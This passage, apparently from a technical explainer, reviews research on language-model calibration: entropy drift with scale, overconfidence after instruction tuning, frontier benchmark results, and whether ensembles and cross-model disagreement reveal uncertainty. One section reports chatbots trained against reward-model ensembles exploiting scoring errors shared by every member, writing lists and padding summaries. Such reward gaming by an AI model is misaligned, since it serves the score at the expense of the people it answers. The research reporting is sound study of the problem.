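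In a long text, each token that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ask whether this improves with scale. They use a measure from earlier work called entropy calibration. Let $\hat p$ be the model and $p^*$ the distribution of human text. The model is entropy calibrated if

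$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\hat p}\bigl[-\log\hat p(Y)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy of its own text}}\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*}\bigl[-\log\hat p(Y)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}.$$

The left-hand side is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the text the model writes, and the right-hand side is the model's loss when predicting human text. Text becomes incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. Base models write text with too much entropy. Their entropy per token rises as the text gets longer, while their loss on human text stays roughly constant.

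Cao and colleagues offer a deliberately simple explanation, based on a model that counts $m$ training tokens and writes by drawing from them at random. If the model draws a token that appeared only once in training, it cannot reliably predict what should follow, and it produces high-entropy nonsense from then on. If the chance of this is one in a thousand at each step, about 63% of texts will have turned into nonsense after a thousand tokens.

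More data makes such rare tokens less likely, but how quickly depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The tokens seen exactly once are mostly those with a probability near $1/m$, which means a rank near $m^{1/\alpha}$, and there are roughly that many of them. Each makes up $1/m$ of the training data, so the chance of drawing one is about

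$$\frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m}=m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

Cao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 1.5 for computer code, which gives an exponent of −0.33. A set of human-written stories had an $\alpha$ of 1.114, which gives an exponent of −0.10. In ordinary text, new rare words keep appearing nearly as fast as old ones become familiar. Wikipedia text had an $\alpha$ of 0.918, which gives a slightly positive exponent. This is best read as roughly zero, because the formula assumes an infinite vocabulary and so applies only when $\alpha$ is above 1.

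Cao and colleagues then measured the gap between entropy and loss in four families of real models: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, for up to 1,024 tokens. The fitted exponents were:

| Model families | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Llama 2 | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
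| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is proportional to $m^{-0.10}$. Dividing the error by ten would therefore require multiplying $m$ by $10^{1/0.10}=10^{10}$, or ten billion times as much data. With an exponent of −0.33, a factor of about a thousand is enough. Cao and colleagues fitted the exponents to the number of parameters, so applying them to data assumes that developers increase both in proportion.

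The improvement is still noticeable over the range of model sizes tested. Qwen2.5's largest model has 144 times as many parameters as its smallest, so an exponent of −0.13 implies about half the error of the smallest model. For code, an exponent of −0.35 implies a reduction of more than 80%. The match with the simple theory is encouraging but rests on only three datasets. Changes in training data may also explain the newer families' better exponents.

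Developers usually suppress the drift by excluding improbable tokens during generation, which makes the text more coherent but less varied. Cao and colleagues prove that an algorithm could in principle correct the entropy without worsening the loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be, but the procedure is impractical. Instruction tuning also lowers the entropy but raises the loss on human text, and in the largest models it lowers the entropy too far.

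### What training after pretraining does

Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chatbot. Developers train the model on example conversations, then usually on preferences or rewards that make it more likely to give answers that people prefer or automatic checks score highly. Unlike log loss, a reward for good answers generally doesn't favour accurate probabilities, so the calibration mechanism no longer applies.

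Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version further trained only on example conversations were both trained with log loss, and both were better calibrated than a version with further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This suggests that the change in training objective worsens calibration, rather than the training on conversations.

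The effect is large. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured it on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
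| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

Among the base models, ECE has no clear trend with size. After tuning, it falls with size in Gemma but is higher in the two larger Qwen models than in the smallest.

The apparent benefit of scale in the Gemma models mostly reflects higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the tuned Gemma models had mean confidences of about 80%, 94%, 93% and 96%, from smallest to largest. The larger models were right more often, so their accuracy came closer to their confidence, which was already near its maximum. In the Qwen models, the implied confidence rose with size, from 61% to 80% to 88%. Hu and colleagues also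 report that tuning raised confidence from about 40% to over 90% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro. The table gives the ECE:

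| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. The ECE rose much less in the larger model of each pair, but that model was also more accurate, and dividing the ECE in the last column by the error rate removes most of its advantage. From the smaller model to the larger, this ratio falls from 0.54 to 0.53 in Llama, from 0.89 to 0.82 in Qwen3, and from about 1 to 0.96 in Gemma 3.

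These results come from finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of size. A developer may use different data or tuning methods for the small and large versions. It is safer to conclude that turning a base model into a chatbot changes calibration far more than increasing model size does. Comparing a small base model with a large chatbot could therefore easily make scale appear to harm calibration.

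The template matters partly because models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. When the model chose from a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high", its confidence was 27 percentage points higher on average for answers in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

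The percentages that models stated were especially poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to give a percentage for each of the four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. With tuning and the template, the ECE fell as model size increased, from 0.51 to 0.41 across the two Llama sizes and from 0.71 to 0.68 across the two Gemma sizes, but it rose from 0.65 to 0.68 in Qwen3.

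Anyone who has the weights can reverse much of the damage from tuning. Hu and colleagues blended the weights of the base and tuned versions of a model. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a blend with 70% of the tuned version reduced ECE from the tuned model's 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0%. In the Gemma family, the accuracy gain from blending on MMLU-Pro increased with size, to more than four percentage points for the 12B and 27B models. However, the blend may lose some safety training.

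### Frontier models in 2026

The developers of the strongest models publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had included them. The available figures therefore come mostly from outside testers, who usually have to rely on the models' stated confidence.

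ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on arithmetic, spatial reasoning, exact words in books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and random guessing with an honest 25% confidence earns 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 0.367.

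Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the larger models may have done better partly because they were right more often. Newer models did not always do better, since Flash-Lite scored worse than Google's models of the previous generation. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal.

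Results are much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In the method described in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), each model gives an answer and a confidence. The testers then compute a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026. The last column adds the calibration error each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

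| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

The stronger models have lower calibration errors, but again much of the improvement comes from being right more often. Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration error was only slightly lower than it would have been if its confidence had been 100% on every answer. The gap was considerably larger for Claude and GPT-5 Pro.

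The benchmark's design exaggerates the problem. It includes only questions that several leading models got wrong or, if the questions were multiple-choice, answered no better than chance. A model that is calibrated over all questions can still look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models failed them. The answer key also has mistakes. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Where the key is wrong, a confident correct answer would count as a confident error.

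Some factual benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions and gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. When it appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm behind the benchmark, also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right.

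The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains, which a developer can change by instruction. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while another gets 40 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40. Their hallucination rates are 75% and 33%, although both are right two times in three when they answer. The rate also doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

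*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online rendering of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6, and was unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% were wrong, so the model gave a wrong answer about twice as often as it expressed doubt.

Two tests from autumn 2026 cover the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither covers the flagship models released since. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, the model gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Confidence that varies so little is little help in choosing which answers to check. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings covered more of the scale.

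The other test, from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After flawed and already solved problems were excluded, 87 remained. The model's mean forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Letting the model choose the problems probably worsened these scores, because it favoured problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated.

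The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician deciding where to spend computing time could use this ranking and ignore the percentages. The AUROC is uncertain because it depends on only nine successes, five of which came from two lines of argument.

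## Whether larger networks make more diverse ensembles

A deep ensemble can reveal epistemic uncertainty only if its members differ. On the optimistic view, members differ more as networks grow, because a more flexible network can fit the same data in more ways.

In a toy problem with two data points, (0, 0) and (1, 0), only one straight line passes through both, so an ensemble of straight lines fitted to them would agree everywhere. But the parabola $y = c\,x(x-1)$ passes through both points for any value of $c$. The curves with $c=1$ and $c=-1$ agree at the data, differ by 0.5 halfway between the points, and differ by 12 at $x=3$. They disagree where the data do not determine the output, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should reflect.

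The argument can fail on the same problem. If the training procedure always produces the flattest curve, every run returns $c=0$ and the members agree even at $x=3$, far from any data. Flexibility makes diversity possible, but the amount depends on the training procedure. Wilson and Izmailov, who argue for flexible networks, also hold that the number of parameters has no significance by itself and that the functions the network favours are what matter.

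### Separate runs find different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 64% to 90%, and measured how much the learned functions differed. Two runs from different random starts ended with almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on many labels. Snapshots from a single run had much more similar weights and predictions.

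The researchers also tried getting several networks from one training run, which takes less compute than training each network separately. They moved the trained weights in random directions, switched off random units, or drew new weights from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the last steps of training. The resulting networks could have weights far from the original's and still compute nearly the same function. The table shows how far the predictions of five networks diverged from their average on photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10.

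| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps from one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Predictions from separate training runs differed about two and a half times as much as those from the best alternative. A curved path still usually connects the solutions from two runs, and along it accuracy hardly changes while the predictions change considerably.

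There is less evidence on the effect of scale. Fort and colleagues observed that the advantage of separate training runs over sampling around one solution grew with harder problems and more powerful networks. However, they changed the dataset along with the network, ending with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The advantage could also have grown because samples around one solution became more alike, even if separate runs became no more different from each other.

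Raw disagreement is a poor basis for comparing networks of different accuracy anyway. If two networks have accuracy $a$ on a problem with $C$ classes and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on a fraction

$$d = 2a(1-a) + (1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the inputs. The first term counts inputs where only one network is right, and the second counts inputs where both are wrong in different ways. With ten classes, $d$ is 18.9% at 90% accuracy but only 2.0% at 99%. Better networks will therefore disagree less on familiar images even if their errors remain unrelated. For this reason the researchers divided disagreement by the error rate. Even separate runs fell short of the level that unrelated errors would give.

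### The Bayesian reading

If separate training runs find different functions that all fit the data, averaging them closely resembles Bayesian model averaging. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes this approximation as replacing the posterior with an average of point masses, each at a separate local optimum.

One objection is that the two kinds of averaging have different purposes. A Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is right and averages only because there is not yet enough data to identify it. As data accumulate, the average concentrates on that setting. Some older ensembling methods instead combine simple models into a richer one, and they keep combining them however much data there is. Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles behave like the Bayesian average. All members have the same architecture and training data, so with enough data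 they should converge on the same function.

In a test on a small regression problem, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to a near-exact Bayesian answer than did a standard method that approximates the posterior around one solution. That method was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it didn't help. The test supports covering several solutions, but it doesn't show how good an approximation the ensemble is for networks too large to have a near-exact answer.

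### Four small networks or one large one

No one disputes that an ensemble outperforms its individual members, but the computation for the extra members could have gone into a larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks matched on performance rather than parameter count, to test whether the ensembles still had an advantage.

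In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider variant, had almost the same Brier score (here, the sum of squared errors over all ten labels). The score was about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matched performance.

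Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks and found that ensembles had no special robustness to shifted data, despite their reputation for it. Among single networks, performance on the original test set largely predicts performance on a shifted one. Ensembles followed the same trend in accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score, whereas especially robust ensembles would have done better than it predicts. Combining different architectures did not help. The researchers couldn't run the test with ECE, because a network's ECE on familiar images barely predicts its ECE on shifted ones. With a related calibration measure that uses squared gaps, ensembles again had no advantage.

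*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) compared ensembles with single larger networks that had the same total number of parameters. The ensemble members were simple networks with layers 256 units wide, trained on 12,000 examples to predict California house prices. The ensembles had roughly the same error as the larger networks. A single network has about as many parameters as a four-member ensemble when it is twice as wide as each member, because the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width.

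Networks on this problem become overparameterised at a width of about 80. When an ensemble's members were narrower than that, its predictions differed substantially from those of a single large network. As the members grew wider, the difference shrank and the errors of the ensemble and the large network became more correlated. This fits a theorem that Dern and colleagues prove for a simplified kind of network. However, two large ensembles made more similar errors than two large single networks did, which the theory does not predict. The researchers suspect, without having investigated it, that large single networks are less stable to train. If so, an ensemble may at least be more reproducible.

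Ensembles and larger single networks do not always perform equally well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies language models trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Its ensembles average the logits of members that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the data. The fitted loss curve levels off at a lower value as members are added to an ensemble than as parameters are added to a single model. These limits are extrapolations, but they suggest that when data are scarce, an ensemble can reach predictions that a single network would not reach with more parameters. The lower loss does not show that the members' disagreement is informative.

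### What the disagreement tracks

A defender of ensembles can reply that equal accuracy is irrelevant, because only an ensemble has the extra signal of disagreement between its members.

Abe and colleagues tested what this signal contains. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by $U(p) = 1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, which is zero for a certain prediction. As with entropy, the ensemble's uncertainty then splits into two parts:

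$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_y \mathrm{Var}_m\bigl[p_m(y)\bigr]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}.$$

If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' own uncertainty.

As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but they were also more uncertain individually. When they were equally uncertain about shifted and familiar images, their disagreement was nearly the same. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with differences of a few percentage points at most. Disagreement still varied from image to image, but given the members' own uncertainty, it added almost no information about whether an image was shifted.

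In any ensemble, disagreement equals the improvement that averaging the predictions makes over the members' mean Brier score. If the first label in the example is correct, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with a mean of 0.82, and their average prediction scores 0.50. The improvement is 0.32, the same as the disagreement. A larger network improved on largely the same images as the ensemble did, so disagreement also indicates where a larger network would do better.

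That is still useful, because a system could send the images on which small networks disagree to a larger one. But the disagreement is weaker evidence about where to collect more data, which is the usual reason for measuring epistemic uncertainty. The result also weakens the Bayesian interpretation, because samples from an exact posterior should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, even after allowing for noise. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, but they take no position on whether ensembling counts as approximate Bayesian averaging.

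However, the shifted images all belonged to the original classes, and either came from new collections or had added blur or similar damage. The finding may not hold for objects of a new class, where ensemble members can differ more in how they extrapolate.

### Members that share their pretraining

In the ensembles described so far, every member was trained from scratch. Most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model several times, so they usually start all members from one checkpoint and vary only the fine-tuning, the shorter training for a particular task. The members then begin with the same weights and features, so any feature collapse that fine-tuning doesn't undo affects all of them.

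*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, which can learn to exploit scoring errors. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if its members make different errors.

The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times each at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

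The reward models differed when used to choose among answers. When one model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run also gave that answer a high score, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. This gap persisted at the larger sizes. On two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers out of 16 more than half the time at every size.

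Ensembles with this extra diversity worked better. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, a still larger reward model preferred the summary chosen by a single model to the original chatbot's summary 85.3% of the time. Using five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%. A separate language model, acting as judge, also preferred the more diverse ensemble's choices on this task, but it found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on a task that involved giving helpful answers.

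Using different pretraining seeds did not remove the errors that all ensemble members shared. After training against such an ensemble, a chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case every member gave high scores to the same feature, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the chatbot's answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

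*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep value biases from the pretrained models they start from. Fine-tuning on human preferences evidently does not erase these biases, so ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model are likely to share them.

### Do separately built language models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers should be more diverse than any of these ensembles, since they differ in training data, architecture and tuning. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) samples answers from several open models of similar size and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The method requires no extra training and can catch repeated wrong answers that semantic entropy misses, unless the other models make the same mistakes.

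Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Actual mean agreement | 0.423 | 0.600 |
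| Increase if both models come from one company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 |

The last two rows come from a regression, which estimates each factor's effect with the others held fixed. So more accurate models tended to choose the same wrong answers even when they came from different companies. Some of these models may have an undisclosed common origin. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

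Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy differently. Their measure, called CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws one according to its stated probabilities, averaged over the questions. If the models put average probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, the expected agreement is

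$$c_{\text{exp}} = q_1 q_2 + \frac{(1-q_1)(1-q_2)}{k-1}.$$

Suppose two models agree 75% of the time on questions with four options. $\kappa_p$ is 0.63 if each model puts an average probability of 50% on the correct option, but 0.28 if each puts 80% on it, because most of the agreement then comes from both being right.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both test collections. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and switching to the Mamba architecture did not seem to remove it.

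Both corrections assume that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option, and some have a mistaken answer key. Questions that two very accurate models both get wrong probably include an unusually large share of such questions, so some of the apparent convergence could be due to the questions.

Differences in question difficulty can have a similar effect. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, with no other connection between their errors. If half the questions are hard, each model has 50% accuracy. If their errors were independent across all the questions, both would be wrong on 25% of them, but both are wrong on 41%. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant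 cause of the trend they observed.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the excess agreement between language models became much smaller or even reversed when its statistical model allowed questions to differ in difficulty. But it estimated difficulty from the language models' own answers, so it would treat a question they all missed because of a shared blind spot as a hard question. The result also depended on which language models the analysis included, so whether models are unusually alike may always depend on the comparison group.

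When models in an ensemble give the same wrong answer, checking for disagreement misses the error, whether the cause is similar training or a misleading question. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a more diverse set of models would help only with errors caused by similar training.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, but these correlations are weak evidence that the models reason alike. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the outcomes were yes, random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors that correlate at 0.86.

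*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is more informative because it measures agreement about which items the models get wrong. Nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\phi = 0.391$. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

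$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above $1/\phi$, about 2.6. If the correlation rose to 0.6 as models became more capable, the limit would fall to about 1.7.

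## Why disagreement between networks can shrink as they widen

Increasing the size of networks may make them agree more, as shared data and shared pretraining do. Kirsch calls this effect of size epistemic uncertainty collapse, and his explanation starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

Suppose we randomly divide many separately trained networks into $S$ groups of $M$ and average the predictions within each group. The averages of small groups differ by chance, but as $M$ grows, they approach the mean prediction of all the networks that the training procedure could produce. Two very large groups therefore make nearly the same prediction on every input, even where the individual networks disagree strongly.

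The disagreement has moved, as the chain rule for mutual information shows:

$$\underbrace{I(y;\,\text{network})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(y;\,\text{group})}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{I(y;\,\text{network}\mid\text{group})}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

The total disagreement depends only on which networks are in the collection, so regrouping them can't change it. Consider four networks, two predicting (0.9, 0.1) and two predicting (0.1, 0.9), with a total disagreement of 0.368 nats. They can be split into pairs in three ways. One split pairs networks that make the same prediction, so all 0.368 nats lie between the pairs. The other two splits put one network of each kind in each pair, so both pairs have the same average prediction and all the disagreement lies within them. A random split therefore leaves an average of 0.123 nats between the pairs.

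Kirsch tried this with 24 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, first separately and then in increasingly large groups, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them about photographs of house numbers shrank steadily. The AUROC for using disagreement to tell these photographs from CIFAR-10 images fell slowly, but Kirsch considers the fall large enough to erase disagreement's advantage over simpler scores such as plain confidence.

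The test increases the size of the groups and reduces their number at the same time. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single network's prediction, the expected variance between the $S$ groups is $\sigma^2(S-1)/24$, which falls 23-fold from the first arrangement to the last. Averaging over 12 networks accounts for a factor of 12, and having only two groups to compare accounts for the remaining factor of nearly two. A spread measured from two numbers is also very noisy, which could lower the AUROC by itself.

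Kirsch found the same decline with random forests, which average many decision trees, so it is not unique to neural networks. Feature collapse, by contrast, is a property of what a network has learned.

### A wide network as a hidden ensemble

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already works like one of these groups, which he calls implicit ensembling. Its matrix multiplications and pooling steps average over many units, so its output may be close to the average of many smaller networks inside it. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the same reason that large groups do. His experiments are consistent with this, but he says they do not prove it.

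In the main experiment, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units in the smallest version and up to 128 times as many in the largest. He then measured how much the networks in each ensemble disagreed on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

| Width multiplier | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC for detecting clothing |
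|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 99%, so better performance alone does not explain the falling disagreement. From the narrowest to the widest networks, disagreement fell by a factor of about four on digits but only about two on clothing. Clothing therefore stood out more in relative terms, and detection improved slightly despite the lower scores.

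The entropy of the average prediction detected clothing slightly better than disagreement did at every width, with an AUROC that rose from 0.833 to 0.851.

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch took one network at 64 times the base width and searched for ten sub-networks inside it. Each sub-network keeps some rows and columns of the weight matrices, with their weights unchanged. The search favoured sub-networks that fitted the training digits and overlapped as little as possible. Their disagreement came close to that of a separately trained ensemble, but the entropy of their average prediction was worse at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

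This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it may seem, because the search favoured sub-networks that differed from one another and so may have created the diversity it found. A network with millions of weights probably contains many sub-networks that can classify MNIST digits, whether or not its output behaves like their average.

Kirsch also tried a method that needs no search. Many image classifiers compute features at each position in a grid and average them just before the last layer. He removed the averaging from several pretrained ImageNet models and treated the positions as ensemble members. In the ResNets, disagreement across a 7×7 grid was better than the original model's entropy at picking out the less accurate predictions, but calibration was worse. After temperature scaling, the advantage remained only among the least uncertain images. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising.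 The positions also cover different parts of the photograph, so they may disagree because, for example, a dog appears only in the left half, which has little to do with what the model hasn't learned.

### Small scores and bad rankings

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, reported the same decline on MNIST and a more serious problem on CIFAR-10. They varied network width and the number of training images together, again with ensembles of ten. They expected large networks trained on few images to disagree most, since so little data leaves most of the weights undetermined. On CIFAR-10, disagreement instead dipped for those networks, and they named this dip the hole. In an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks, disagreement rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand before falling.

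In the hole, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, so the networks disagreed more about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. The result was similar with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation. It switches off random units in a single network and compares the resulting predictions.

Width does not necessarily ruin detection, since large networks trained on many images detected house numbers well. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, which no theory of wide networks can explain. Fellaji and Pennerath leave the causes open.

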